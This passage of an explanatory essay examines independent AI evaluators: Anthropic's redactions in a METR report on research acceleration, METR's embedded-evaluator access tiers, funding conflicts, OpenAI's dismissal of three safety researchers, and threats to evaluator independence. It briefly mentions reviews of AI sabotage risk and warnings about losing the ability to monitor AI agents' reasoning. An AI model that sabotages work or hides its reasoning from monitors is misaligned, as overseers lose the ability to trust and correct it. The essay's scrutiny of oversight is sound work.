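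Anthropic redacted not only individual numbers but also the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR could publish only a summary of the kinds of data, thezvi reports. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld information from METR because it judged it too sensitive, and the interviews with staff excluded some topics. METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

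In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It also conceded, Infobae reports, that the report is not transparent about the evidence and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might reasonably have reached a different conclusion from the hidden evidence, and outsiders can't find out whether one would.

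The redactions also limited what people could argue about. Outsiders such as Toby Ord could dispute what the published test scores showed, but they could not examine the evidence that METR found more persuasive. Only readers who already trusted METR had reason to assume that the redacted evidence was stronger than the published evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice in this trade-off, but said the company was still weighing it. He also said that METR had "complete independence" to form its own conclusions, and that in the following weeks Anthropic would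 publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

His second reason is plausible, because a competitor would want a detailed account of how Anthropic made its research faster. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A reader can't tell from a blank passage which reason led Anthropic to remove it.

METR's conclusion could also have been either good or bad news for Anthropic. Rapid acceleration is alarming for safety, but investors might well like a company whose models improve twice as fast as before. A reader who suspects METR of being too friendly to Anthropic therefore can't assume that Anthropic would have preferred a different answer.

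An evaluator can offer some protection by judging the redactions itself. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the original text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers still rely on METR's judgement, but they learn whether the company has hidden something they need. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR could say that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That report was about the danger from AI agents inside companies, so it may have needed fewer of the commercial secrets that explain why research is speeding up.

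Someone with legal power could also read the whole report. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could compare METR's conclusions with the hidden evidence without publishing it, although it would probably need its own experts to understand the material.

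### METR's staff inside Anthropic

McCandlish described the work behind the November report as separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme, which has different rules. On 15 October 2026 the company announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, except for customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason.

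Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. This is an argument for trusting an evaluator's judgement where the public can't have the evidence, so a lot depends on what the evaluator may publish. Clubic describes three levels:

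| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | specific investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | only with Anthropic's agreement |
| Second | wider access | free, apart from redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Third | close to an employee's | the same as at the second level |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. SecureBio, at the first level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish.

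These terms are better for readers than those for the November report, which allowed Anthropic to remove anything non-public. How much better depends on how Anthropic applies the categories. It has named computing and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and METR's findings about the speed of research relied partly on such information. If the permitted redactions cover similar details, the next report on this subject could have as many gaps as the last.

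The arrangement is also voluntary. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the arrangement followed concerns among researchers and evaluators that AI companies could have too much influence over outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. A company that can withdraw access has some influence over a review even if it doesn't edit the text.

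Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures used for decades, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving little for its own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for.

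Krell's objection is a good reason for METR to publish a list of what it did not have time to examine. Otherwise, readers could assume that an embedded team with long access had looked at everything.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still doubt that it is independent of Anthropic. Clubic reports that they point to Anthropic's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR also came. Financial rules can't remove this suspicion, because it is about what METR's staff believe and whom they know. Published evidence could do more, because readers can check a calculation even if they don't share the opinions of the people who made it.

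Accenture's position is different because Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of its work, which includes simulated attacks, safeguard tests and alignment evaluations. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

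The letter's concern about other business goes beyond fees. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but an auditor that also earns money by selling the company's products jointly with it has more to lose from a harsh report. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the work, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

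Commercial ties can also make readers suspicious of an ordinary choice of method. Suppose Accenture decided to re-run some of Anthropic's tests instead of designing new ones because it was short of time. Readers could easily think it was avoiding tests that would embarrass a business partner. Accenture could reduce this suspicion by publishing its plan and its reasons before testing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

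An embedded evaluator learns a lot by talking to employees, so those employees need to feel free to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the incident.

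Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the industry is losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang thought the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

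OpenAI denies all of this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

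Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the researchers dispute the alleged violations and OpenAI has not published the details. But the dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is true. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid telling an evaluator anything that could be sensitive, and the evaluator might not realise it.

Evaluation methods differ in how much they depend on employees speaking freely, and a team that attacks a model through its public interface doesn't depend on it. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing staff, as well as reading transcripts and studying how the company trained the model. METR also interviewed staff for its November report on Anthropic. A company can help by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell evaluators, and evaluators can compare what staff say with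 internal records that weren't prepared for the evaluation.

### Does working inside a company change an evaluator's methods?

An evaluator who spends months inside a company may start to use the company's measures and its definition of the danger without being asked to. Kalkar and colleagues, who object to a narrow focus on the developer, see an early warning of this in the growing tendency to call independent evaluators "embedded".

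*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the power to design an evaluation from control over the models, computing and money it needs. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten national institutes in three joint tests. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control these resources had at most partial independence. For example, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but the paper found no record that the institute ran any models itself.

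The finding follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without anyone else's approval. Most of the cases also involve dependence on foreign institutions rather than on the developer being assessed. Still, the distinction is relevant to METR, which can choose its own questions at Anthropic but relies on the company for access. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that this kind of dependence puts researchers under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

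One commenter on Shlegeris's post compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, which the commenter said stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning. He said Redwood was mostly not in that position, because losing its official relationships with AI developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. An evaluator with plenty of other work can more easily insist on a method that the company dislikes.

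METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report after seeing non-public material, and it later disputed the company's claim about an early-warning threshold. These cases are good evidence that access has not made METR accept Anthropic's conclusions, but weaker evidence that its methods are independent, because METR was examining Anthropic's arguments and, in its study of the speed of progress, used Anthropic's own index.

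None of this work came from the embedded team, so the team's effect on METR's methods is a separate question. METR could look for an effect by having the six embedded employees write down which dangers they would investigate, and how, before they see much of Anthropic's own analysis. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, have no access to the embedded team's work, so they could also plan a separate evaluation of the same model, and METR could later compare the two plans. If the embedded team kept leaving out dangers that the other researchers included, without a good reason from the internal evidence, that would suggest the six had begun to see the model as Anthropic does.
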